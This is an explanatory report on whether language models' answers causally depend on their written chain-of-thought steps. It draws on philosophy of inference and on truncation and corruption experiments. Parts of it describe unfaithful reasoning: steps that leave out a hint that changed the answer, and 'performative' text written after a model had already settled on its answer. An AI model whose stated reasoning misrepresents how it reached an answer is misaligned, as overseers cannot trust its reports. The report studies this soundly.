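# Counterfactual dependence of answers on stated steps as a criterion for machine reasoning

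## What the causal condition on reasoning says and how it can be tested

A language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When given a hard question, a model often writes several sentences of working before its answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought and divide it into steps. In most experiments, each step is one sentence. Developers now train many models to write long chains of thought and sell them as reasoning models.

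Philosophers commonly hold that a thinker reasons to a conclusion only if the premises produce it. This report calls that requirement the causal condition. A language model that writes steps before its answer might work the answer out from those steps, or it might derive the answer from the question alone. Experimenters test something close to the causal condition by cutting, falsifying or rewording the steps, leaving the question unchanged, and checking whether the answer changes.

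Most accounts of reasoning require more than the causal condition, so meeting it would not be enough for a model to count as reasoning. If a model failed the condition, that would cast doubt only on the claim that it reasoned from the steps it wrote, because it might still have reasoned in some other way inside the network.

### Inference and causation

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, asks what inferring consists in. His example is a man who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. The man knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, and he concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian uses "inference" to mean reasoning with beliefs, in which a person starts from some beliefs and then adds new ones or gives up old ones.

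A person can have the thoughts that make up an inference, in the right order, without inferring anything. Suppose a man remembers that it rained, recalls that if it rained the streets are wet, and then looks out of the window and sees the wet street. He has the same three thoughts in the same order as someone who inferred the third from the first two, but his belief about the street comes from looking out of the window. A transcript of the thoughts would be the same in both cases. A chain of thought is such a transcript, so it cannot by itself show whether the conclusion was inferred from the earlier steps.

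Boghossian accepts that in reasoning the earlier thoughts must cause the later one, but he denies that this is enough. Philosophers usually make the point with deviant causal chains, in which a reason causes a belief by some strange route. He thinks such cases make it seem that the only problem is the indirect route, and his own example involves direct causation. A habitual depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", and this regularly causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world. Although the first thought directly and reliably causes the second, he has not inferred one from the other, because he does not regard his own enjoyment as any support for the claim about suffering.

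Boghossian's Taking Condition says that a person infers only if he takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, rejects the condition because the thinker would need a further inference to be guided by this taking, and so on without end. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, object, among other things, that it seems to demand concepts that children and animals lack. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects it but keeps "the right kind of causal dependence" between premises and conclusion.

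Smithies also reads the depressive differently. On the most natural telling, the man already believed that the world is full of suffering, and the cheerful thought only called that belief to mind, so it was the belief's trigger and not its ground. Both diagnoses keep the causal condition as one requirement among others. McHugh and Way likewise assume that inference involves mental causation, and Wright says the notion of acting for a reason "wears causality on its sleeve".

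Another proposal would make the experiments on machines unnecessary. On this proposal, premises are a thinker's reasons if they cause the belief and the thinker would cite them when asked, even if he did not take them to support the belief at the time. Boghossian rejects this. What a person would say is good evidence about his reasons, but it cannot make something his reason, because a reason has to help cause the belief and a later report cannot determine what caused it. The same applies to a model that lists its steps, or repeats them when a user asks how it reached its answer.

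The Taking Condition is hard to apply to a language model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that on such demanding accounts a model without beliefs and intentions cannot reason, and that philosophers dispute whether models have any. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses a less demanding view, due to Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, on which a rule built into the architecture of a mind can guide inference directly and fill much of the role that Boghossian assigns to taking. An experimenter can test the causal condition without settling whether models have beliefs and intentions, but the test substitutes written steps for the premises a thinker accepts and a written answer for the conclusion. Sentences are not judgments, so a result about the sentences bears on reasoning only as far as the substitution is fair.

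### Having a reason and believing for it

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, treat inference as one case of a wider relation called basing, which links a belief to the reasons for which a person holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, basing separates good reasons that help to justify a belief from good reasons that the person merely has.

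*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) illustrates the difference with a student who ignores a teacher's sound explanation but gives the right answer anyway. An excellent reason for the answer is available, but the student does not hold the answer for that reason and so does not know it. The paper argues that language models are generally in the same position, because it finds that they act correctly while giving faulty explanations and diagnose problems correctly without producing a working repair. These mismatches are grounds for suspicion, but they do not test whether the answer depends on the explanation, since a good explanation could have no effect on the answer and a bad one could fully determine it. Testing this requires changing the explanation and observing whether the answer changes.

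Most theories of basing are causal, though some philosophers deny that a reason must cause a belief based on it. Kevin McCain's 2012 causal account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is similar to the experiments on models. It explains causation in terms of interventions. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way, setting redundant causes aside. A belief is then based on a set of reasons when each reason is an actual and direct cause of the belief, and the reasons together would sustain it if all its other direct causes were switched off.

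McCain's requirement that causes be direct has an odd consequence. Suppose Sally believes p, and that if p then q, and infers q. She also believes that if q then t, and infers t. On McCain's account, her belief in t is based on q and the second conditional, but not on p, which is not a direct cause of it. McCain replies that her belief in t still depends on p, even though it is not based on p. A chain of thought often has the same structure, in which early steps support later ones and only the last step directly affects the answer. Whether an early step is one of the answer's grounds depends on whether indirect influence counts.

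### How a model gets from question to answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner describe, the model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", the most likely token is "be". The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. A mechanism called attention lets the processing at each position use information from earlier positions, weighted by relevance. So when the model writes its answer, its input includes the question and every step it has written.

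*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) sets this out as a formula. With Q for the question, S for the steps and A for the answer, and leaving out the instruction that goes with the question, it comes to

p(S, A | Q) = p(S | Q) × p(A | Q, S).

The model writes the steps S with a probability that depends on the question Q, then writes the answer A with probability p(A | Q, S), which can depend on both the question and the steps. The formula doesn't determine how much each of them affects the answer. If p(A | Q, S) equals p(A | Q) whatever the steps contain, the steps make no difference. If it equals p(A | S), the question influences the answer only through the steps. Intermediate cases are also possible.

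Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, is sceptical that language models reason because a model is a fixed mapping from a stretch of text to probabilities for the next token, applied repeatedly. Højer argues that a model's apparent logic consists of regularities learned from the training data. This may be a good argument about the word "reasoning", but it does not settle whether a model's answers depend causally on its stated steps, because a fixed mapping can be highly sensitive to those steps or hardly sensitive at all.

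There is a general reason to expect answers to hard problems to depend somewhat on the written steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) reviews theoretical results showing that a single pass through a standard network can carry out only a limited depth of computation, which does not grow with the problem. Written steps let the model record a partial result and continue from it. The model does not need to do this on an easy question, but it may write steps anyway.

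The possible routes form a causal graph whose nodes are the question, the steps and the answer, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. One arrow runs from the question to the steps and another from the steps to the answer, forming the route through the chain of thought. A third runs directly from the question to the answer. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) used this graph in *Making Reasoning Matter* and treated the steps as a mediator, a variable through which another variable's influence passes. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) call the direct arrow a shortcut in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*.

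The drawing allows for all three arrows but doesn't show which of them carry influence in a given model on a given question. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) points out that a token can depend on any of the tokens to its left, so the order of the text fits many causal structures. *FACT-E* (2026) adds another cause, the model's internal knowledge. A model that has stored the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia may use it to write both a true step and a true answer, and the two will agree even if neither influenced the other. Agreement between a step and an answer is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other.

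### Intervention, total effect and direct effect

An intervention avoids this problem. The experimenter changes the steps, keeps the question and the model the same, and has the model answer. Any stored knowledge that shaped the original steps did not shape the changes, so a different answer must result from the changes.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the standard definitions of total and direct effects. The total effect of X on Y is how Y changes when someone sets X to a new value and lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect is the change in Y when the variables between X and Y are held fixed. In Pearl's classic example, a birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so the total effect may look small even though the direct effect is harmful. Courts also consider the direct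 effect in discrimination cases when they ask whether the employer would have acted the same way if the applicant had been of another sex or race "and everything else had been the same".

In the three-node graph, the question affects the answer both directly and indirectly, through the chain of thought, and its total effect includes both routes. The experimenter can measure the direct effect by changing the question but keeping the old steps, and the indirect effect by keeping the question but inserting steps written for a different one.

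Paul and colleagues ran this pair of interventions. One of their questions was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version replaced Vulcan with Neptune. In the original steps, Poseidon and Vulcan stand for different elements and come from different mythologies. In the altered steps, Poseidon and Neptune share similar roles. Giving a model the question about Vulcan with the steps about Neptune shows how far it follows the steps, and the reverse pairing, the question about Neptune with the steps about Vulcan, shows how far it follows the question.

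They scored each effect as a drop in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ChatGPT lost about 56 percentage points when it received the wrong steps and about 1 point when it received the wrong question. GPT-4, the stronger model, lost 21 points with the wrong steps and 30 with the wrong question. The same graph therefore fitted both models, but the steps had the larger effect on ChatGPT's answers and the question had the larger effect on GPT-4's. Both models are old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. Scoring by accuracy also misses some effects, because a switch from one wrong answer to another leaves accuracy unchanged, and a switch from wrong to right cancels one from right to wrong. Many individual answers could therefore have depended on the steps even where the average effect is near zero.

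Their intervention replaced the whole chain of thought at once. When only one step is changed, its effect on the answer can be measured in two ways. The total effect is the effect of changing the step when the later steps may change in response, and the direct effect is the effect of changing it while the later steps stay as they are. The two can differ because an early step can influence the answer directly or through the steps after it. They are the same for the whole chain because there are no later steps to hold fixed.

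A shop has three boxes of twelve pens and gives away six. Asked how many are left, a model writes "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 − 6 = 30", then the answer 30. An experimenter changes 36 to 38 in the first step. If the model rewrites everything after that step, it may well write "38 − 6 = 32" and answer 32. This change in the answer is the total effect of the edit. If the experimenter instead keeps the original second step, the text directly before the answer still reads "36 − 6 = 30", and the model will probably answer 30. The direct effect is then zero, even though the first step influences the answer through the second.

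The size of a direct effect also depends on the values the other variables are held at. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if aspirin is held at zero, the untreated level, but it has one if aspirin is held at some positive dose. Pearl calls the effect natural when the variables in between keep the values they would have had without the change, and controlled when the experimenter chooses the values. In the shop problem, if the second step had read "subtract 6 from that number", changing 36 to 38 could have changed the answer even with the second step's wording held fixed. A finding that a step has no direct effect therefore applies to that step with those particular later steps in place.

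Natural direct effects are hard to measure in people because the experimenter would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. They are easier to measure in a language model, which can be given the same question any number of times, with one step altered and no memory of the earlier run. Answers can still vary by chance when the model samples its tokens at random, so experimenters either make it choose the most likely token every time or compare the probabilities of the answers before and after the change.

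### The criterion

In the experiments, an answer counts as reasoned from the stated steps only if it depends counterfactually on them, meaning that it would have been different had the steps been absent or different. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) states much the same test, requiring that the prediction change accordingly when someone alters the justification. Nwadike and colleagues word it more carefully, saying that if a model really relies on its steps, then changing a step that *should* affect the solution should predictably affect the output. Their wording allows for steps that no competent reasoner would need, such as a restatement of the question, and requires the output to change in the right way.

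The criterion treats counterfactual dependence as necessary for reasoning, but dependence is not sufficient, as the case of the depressive and deviant causal chains more generally show. Dependence is also not quite the same as causation, because a step can help produce an answer that would have been the same without it. This happens when two causes are both at work and either would have been enough (overdetermination), or when a backup would have produced the answer if the actual cause had not (pre-emption). Counterfactual dependence is the part of the causal condition that an experimenter can observe, and on most questions dependence and causation occur together.

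*Correlation or Causation* divides the observed effect of an intervention by the largest possible effect, so that models of unequal accuracy can be compared. For example, if an intervention lowers one model's score from 0.9 to 0 and another's from 0.7 to 0, the raw effects differ even though both scores have fallen as far as they can.

### Causing, representing and supporting an answer

Researchers often report results of this kind as findings about faithfulness, a word that covers several distinct claims. It can mean that the steps cause the answer, that they accurately represent the process that produced it (the sense that fits the word best), or that they are good reasons for it. A chain of thought can satisfy any one of these claims and fail the others.

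The literature on faithfulness often merges three properties of stated steps, namely that they cause the answer, that they represent the computation that produced it, and that they are good reasons for it. *SIFT* (2026) defines faithfulness as whether the computation described in the steps causally produces the answer, which combines the first two. *Scaling Latent Reasoning* calls a process faithful if it is procedurally correct and causally coupled to the answer, which combines the first and third. *FACT-E* uses "intra-chain faithfulness" for the logical links between steps and the correctness of their content, which is close to the third alone. Because the definitions differ, two papers can disagree about whether a model is faithful while agreeing on the facts.

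Steps can cause an answer and still misrepresent how it came about. In a common experiment, the question includes a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its steps never mention the professor, many researchers call the steps unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced this result on three small models, where the test classified at least 80 per cent of the cases as unfaithful. They then traced the hint's effect and found that part of it could pass through the steps even when the steps didn't mention the hint.

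Zaman and Srivastava prefer to call many such steps incomplete, since no short text could list every influence on a large network. When they sampled one model sixteen times per case with the professor hint, at least one chain of thought mentioned the hint in close to 90 per cent of cases, but extra samples barely helped for hints hidden in formatting or metadata. Brevity therefore explains only some of the omissions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined timing, comparing the point at which nine models internally settled on an answer with the point at which the answer appeared in the text. These points often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing steps after it had settled. The paper concludes that a chain of thought can improve accuracy and still fail to show when the answer was formed.

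The reverse is also possible. *Scaling Latent Reasoning* describes a network that does its sequential work in internal states, from which researchers can decode text along the way. The paper treats that text as a readout rather than part of the mechanism. If the readout is accurate, it represents the process without playing any part in it.

Jia and colleagues distinguish three parts of faithfulness: whether the steps contain enough to fix the answer, whether they capture everything in the question that bears on it, and whether changing them changes it. They note that each can hold without the others, and that only the last requires an intervention. One of their results suggests that how candid the steps are may be a poor guide to how much they affect the answer. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, one model acknowledged the hint in 89 per cent of cases and another in 54 per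 cent. When the researchers hid the steps from each model as it answered, the more candid model's answers shifted less. They attribute this to a bias in that measure, and an alternative based on the network's local sensitivity to each token gave the order they expected. Two models are too few to rule out the simpler explanation that the more candid model relied less on what it wrote.

A reader can often judge whether the steps are good reasons from their content alone, without testing the model. Nwadike and colleagues call steps valid if each is correct by the rules of its subject and they agree with one another and with the conclusion. Invalid steps can still affect an answer. An arithmetical slip that leads to a wrong total meets the causal condition, just as a person who reasons badly from false premises is still reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which models trained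 on invalid or even nonsensical steps performed better than others, which suggests that text can help a model reach correct answers without giving any reason for them. The student who ignores the teacher has a valid explanation available, but it has no effect on what he writes.

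## Truncation tests, which cut the steps short

A truncation test, also called early answering, changes a chain of thought in the simplest way, by leaving out its end. The experimenter stops the chain after some number of steps, makes the model answer immediately, and compares that answer with the one it gave after the full chain. If the two match, the model could reach its answer without the missing steps.

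### The procedure

A bakery bakes five trays of eight rolls, sells 25 rolls, packs the rest in bags of three and sells each bag for £2. A model is asked how much the bags bring in. It writes four steps, "5 × 8 = 40", "40 − 25 = 15", "15 ÷ 3 = 5" and "5 × 2 = 10", and answers £10. The experimenter then makes five versions of this reasoning, keeping the first 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps. For each version, the model is given the question, the remaining steps and a prompt for the answer. Suppose it answers £20 with no steps, £30 with one, and £10 with two, three or four. Cutting the last one or two steps then leaves the answer unchanged, but cutting three or four changes it.

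Comparing the full chain with the version that has no steps (the no-steps baseline) shows whether the chain as a whole made a difference. Versions cut off partway through show where the difference arose.

Experimenters need to take care in how they ask for the answer, because a model can keep reasoning after the cut. Reasoning models write their steps between special markers, so experimenters usually insert the marker that ends the thinking and then ask for the answer. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) found that two of their three models kept reasoning in the space meant for the answer when cut off very early. They prevented this by writing the opening of the answer box themselves, so the model could only fill it in. Without that precaution, a model can replace the steps it has lost, and the test will understate how much the answer depends on them.

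Truncation measures neither the total effect nor the direct effect of a step, because it removes the later steps altogether. *LIFT* (2025) expresses the result for step i as a difference of log-probabilities,

log p(A | Q, S) − log p(A | Q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁),

where Q, S and A are again the question, the steps and the answer, and s₁ to sᵢ₋₁ are the steps before step i. A large value means that step i and all the steps after it together make the answer much more probable. It does not single out any one of them. In return, the model reads only steps that it wrote itself. A step that an experimenter has edited may look odd in its place, and the oddness alone might change the answer.

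### The original experiment

Lanham, Chen and colleagues proposed the test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Their model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and had been trained to act as a helpful assistant. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Three covered school science (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA). The others covered algebra word problems (AQuA), logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam (LogiQA), exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and completing short passages (HellaSwag).

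The model wrote 100 chains for each question, with some randomness in the choice of words. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by present standards, and 89 per cent had between three and six. In one AQuA problem, 30 per cent of a fictional population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures, got 7.2 per cent and chose that option. The researchers cut every chain after each sentence, asked the model for its single most likely answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer given after the full chain.

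Plotted against the share of the chain that the model saw, the share of matching answers forms a curve that ends at 100 per cent. The curve is high from the start if the steps change little, and it stays low until late if the answer depends on the last steps. Lanham and colleagues summarised each curve by the area over it, which is the region between the curve and the 100 per cent line. For chains of n steps, let mₖ be the share of answers that match after the first k steps. With straight lines between the points,

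area over the curve = 1 − (1/n) × [ (m₀ + m₁)/2 + (m₁ + m₂)/2 + … + (mₙ₋₁ + mₙ)/2 ].

For the bakery chain, m₀ to m₄ are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The four terms in the bracket are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and sum to 2.5, so the area is 1 − 2.5/4 = 0.375. If the model had answered £10 with no steps and after every cut, the area would be 0. If it had reached £10 only after the fourth step, the area would be 0.875, the highest possible score for a four-step chain. The practical maximum is lower on multiple-choice questions, because some early answers match by luck. A model that guessed among five options until it saw the last of four steps would score about 0.7.

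For each task, Lanham and colleagues averaged the areas for chains of different lengths, weighting each length by how common it was.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without steps (%) | Accuracy with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 82 | 84 |
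| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

On AQuA, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time, and the early answers seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences. On the three sets of science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time. How much the same model depended on its steps therefore varied widely with the kind of question.

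The lowest scores arise where the model can answer correctly without steps. On ARC Easy it was right 96 per cent of the time both with and without them, so its two answers must have matched at least 92 per cent of the time, which left almost no room for the steps to matter. The score of 0.02 holds for easy science questions but is weak evidence about how the model uses its steps when it cannot answer directly. In the same study, larger models mostly depended less on their steps than a mid-sized one did.

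Dependence on the steps was only weakly related to the gain in accuracy from them. Steps raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet LogiQA had the second-largest area. On HellaSwag they lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the area was larger than on four tasks where steps helped. On such tasks, answers that changed from right to wrong offset those that changed from wrong to right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that forecasts events. The steps changed the model's answer on 33 per cent of questions but improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. A small gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers don't depend on its steps.

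### How much of a long chain can go

Reasoning models write far longer chains than the model of 2023, and much of the recent work on truncation comes from engineers who want to avoid generating unneeded steps. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, tested four reasoning models, among them DeepSeek-R1, on two sets of mathematics problems. In each of 1,880 chains that had led to correct answers, they looked for the shortest prefix, or opening stretch, after which the forced answer was already correct. On average, between 61 and 93 per cent of the steps came after that prefix, depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations, the median chain needed only its first step.

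The share of steps that were needed varied widely between chains. On an algebra problem about the domain of log x², DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps, although the first was enough. The other 85 contained derivations of the same result by several methods and a discussion of whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. On a problem about number bases, it wrote 45 steps, all of which were necessary.

The averages probably understate how much the steps mattered for the chains that needed them. Every version in this experiment kept at least one step, so many of the chains that needed "only the first step" may have needed none. The measure also counts a prefix as sufficient if the model is right at that point, even if it would be wrong again one step later.

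When Zhai and colleagues gave the same prefixes to a different model, GPT-4o mini, it generally needed more of the chain. The share of unneeded steps fell to between 31 and 60 per cent, with a drop of nearly 60 points for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They suggest that Qwen3 is good at extracting answers from text in its own style. It may also be better than GPT-4o mini at solving the problems from the question. A forced answer draws on both the question and the prefix, so a short prefix can be enough because the model hardly needed it.

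Two studies found that harder problems need more of the chain. At the hardest of five levels, Zhai and colleagues found that the unneeded share ranged from 46 to 85 per cent. Ehab and colleagues trained a small program to decide when a model could stop, while the model was still writing. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the program cut 59 per cent of the text on school mathematics, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, it cut only 7 per cent, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Zhai and colleagues, because stopping in time is harder than finding the shortest prefix afterwards.

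Removing the end of a chain usually lowers accuracy less than removing any other part. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing the last segment of each chain reduced the number of tokens by 26.8 per cent and lowered accuracy only from 92.8 to 92.6 per cent.

### The commitment boundary

These results show how much can go, but not how the answer forms along the way. It could become more likely little by little, or it could arrive at one point. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence and recorded how probable the model made it. They used three open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. To compare chains, they rescaled each probability pᵢ as

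(pᵢ − p₀) / (pₙ − p₀),

so that 0 is the model's confidence with no steps and 1 its confidence after the full chain.

For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the rescaled confidence values formed two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1, whereas a gradual increase would have spread them out in between. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence from the previous sentence the commitment boundary. Every chain has a largest rise, so the evidence for a real boundary is the size of that rise, which in the median chain was 4.6 times the second largest.

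The position of the boundary varied more between models than between tasks. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the chain, whereas gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43 to 68 per cent. After the boundary, a model's confidence stayed above the midpoint between its confidence with no steps and its confidence with all of them.

All these figures come from a selected set of chains. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model answered correctly without steps, and chains that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The remaining chains clearly mattered as a whole, so the study can show where in such chains the answer forms, but not how common they are. Scalena and colleagues also discarded chains in which a different intermediate answer began with the same token as the final one, because the probability of that token would then be misleading. For example,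 420 and 49 may both begin with the token "4". This removed about 9 per cent of chains overall but 57 per cent of Gemma 4's on AIME, so its results there come from a minority of its chains.

In many chains, if the model had been forced to answer at some point before the boundary, it would have given, with some confidence, a different answer from the one it gave later. On mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's chains with these intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). Separate chains for the same problem shared most of their intermediate guesses, which suggests that the guesses depend on the problem and are not random noise from forcing an answer.

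Scalena and colleagues also checked the boundary by altering numbers. They took gpt-oss-20b's chains for AIME problems, picked a fixed percentage of the numbers at random, and shifted each by up to five. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers in it. In the other they kept the whole chain and altered numbers only after the boundary.

| Share of numbers altered | Answers that survived, altered before the boundary | Answers that survived, altered after it |
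|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary did far more damage than errors after it. The comparison somewhat favours that result, because the model had no later text when the early numbers were wrong, but could still use the intact early part when the later numbers were wrong. Keeping the original later steps in both conditions would have been a fairer test.

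Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the process without affecting its outcome. The results in the table show that this word is too strong. Cutting those steps left the answer in place, but altering half of their numbers changed it in 28 per cent of cases. In the bakery example, a model that answers £10 after two steps might still answer £12 if the fourth step read "5 × 2 = 12". Under the criterion of counterfactual dependence, an answer depends on the steps if it would have been different had they been absent *or* different. Here the answer does not depend on whether the later steps are present, but when they are, it depends to some extent on their content.

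### Forced answers compared with other measures

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to find out what a model would answer partway through a chain. The first was a forced answer. The second was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the network's internal activity. The third was a reader, a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that saw only the text so far and had to infer which answer the model was heading for, or reply that it was too early to tell. If probes and forced answers identify the final answer long before the reader can, the model is writing as though the question were still open when its answer is already available. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

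They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a corrected version of MMLU, where most questions call for recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that need several steps. On MMLU, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the reader became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved together. The researchers measured this contrast by comparing how fast forced answers and the reader improved along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in rates was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was still present but much weaker for gpt-oss-120b, with differences of 0.334 and 0.185.

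Two of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains illustrate the averages. Asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe gave one answer more than 90 per cent from start to finish. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the chain reached the difference between the two versions, and the text and the probe's answer changed together.

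Boppana and colleagues also looked at backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations, where a chain appears to change course. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. These events were about half as frequent per step in those chains as in the rest (0.020 against 0.045), which suggests that they are usually more than a stylistic habit. The evidence on timing was less clear. Reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains but to precede one in gpt-oss-120b's, and the pattern varied with how much text the researchers searched for a match. Backtracking is therefore a sign that the model was uncertain at some point in the response, but much weaker evidence that the backtracking step itself changed the answer.

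Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the difficulty of the task, while Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The disagreement may come largely from the choice of questions. Boppana and colleagues found the clearest performative chains on MMLU, a set of easy recall questions. Scalena and colleagues used no such set, and they also left out every question that a model could answer correctly without steps.

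Training also affects how often a model changes its initial answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tracked eight models on multiple-choice questions, mostly of kinds where steps improve accuracy only a little. Three were distilled, meaning their developers had trained them on chains written by a stronger reasoning model. The distilled models changed their initial answer in 65 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent for ordinary assistants and for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

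In the distilled models, confidence often jumped near the end of the chain, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole chain was necessary. But the last steps of a chain usually state the answer, as Lanham and colleagues noted of their own chains, so the jump could mean either that the model has completed an argument or only that it has written down an answer it can copy.

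### When a prefix is enough

If a forced answer matches the final one, the question and the prefix together were enough to produce it. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses forced answers to measure what it calls temporal faithfulness, which is whether a model keeps writing after its answer has become recoverable. It treats whether the visible steps caused the answer as a separate question.

The bakery chain shows why the two questions differ. After two steps, the model can already reach £10 by doing the remaining arithmetic unaided. When it has all four steps, it may copy the 10 from the last one, or it may ignore the last two. Truncation gives the same result in both cases because it removes the later steps, so it cannot show whether the model uses them when they are present.

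Later steps may also have effects even when cutting them leaves the answer the same. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a model might consider other answers before returning to its first one. In QwQ-32B, one of the models they tested, confidence moved noticeably even in chains that left the answer unchanged. Scalena and colleagues add that steps after the boundary might adjust the model's confidence or help it with a later question from the user.

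*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) examined chains that a program had stopped early, on questions where the full chain gave a correct answer. The model answered correctly from a shortened text that did not support the answer in only 3 per cent of cases. So the later steps are often unneeded because the argument is already complete. This does not prove that the model used the argument, since it might have reached the same answer from the question alone.

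Forcing an early answer also puts a model in an unusual situation, since it normally continues until it stops on its own. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) warns that asking for only the answer may trigger different processing than asking for steps. Scalena and colleagues call the request for an early answer a "soft intervention" because it pushes the model to answer when it might have continued reasoning.

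Boppana and colleagues found signs of this in the smaller, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, probes predicted the final answer much better than forced answers did throughout the chain. In the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the chain, even though the model had more of its own steps to work from. The network's activity already carried information about the final answer that the forced answers did not reflect. Some answers must therefore change because of the interruption itself, so truncation can make an answer look more dependent on the missing steps than it was, especially in weaker models.

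## Corruption tests, which put errors into the steps

A corruption test makes a step false, whereas a truncation test removes steps. If a model derives its answer from its steps, a false step should usually lead it to a different answer. The test can detect influence that truncation misses, because a model may follow a step even when it could have reached its original answer without it.

### The television example

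Lanham and colleagues ran a corruption test on the same model and questions as their truncation test. A second model, which had not been trained as an assistant, rewrote one sentence of a chain to contain a mistake. The first model received the question, the original steps before that sentence, and the false sentence. It then wrote the rest of the chain and answered, and the researchers compared the new answer with the old one.

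In the problem about televisions, the correct answer was 24 per cent of 30 per cent, or 7.2 per cent. The rewritten step changed the 24 to 20, and this error changed the model's answer. The model calculated that 20 per cent of 30 per cent is 6 per cent, found no such option and chose 4.67 per cent.

Lanham and colleagues say that in such cases the model often picks the option closest to its result, and they give this as an example, but 7.2 is slightly closer to 6 than 4.67 is. Multiple-choice questions can hide an answer's dependence on the steps. If the model had picked 7.2, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have registered no effect even though the mistake had changed the whole calculation.

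The score is again the area over a curve, which now plots how often the answer stays the same against the position of the mistake. It was 0.52 on the algebra problems of AQuA, 0.31 on LogiQA, between 0.11 and 0.23 on five other tasks, and 0.07 on ARC Easy. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as in the truncation test, but every score was higher.

One reason may be that a false step can mislead a model that would have done well with no step at all. Chance may also have contributed, because the model chose its words with some randomness, so a few answers could have changed even if it had continued from the true sentence. On the other hand, some answers may have stayed the same because the rewritten sentence introduced no error. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80 per cent of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth may not have.

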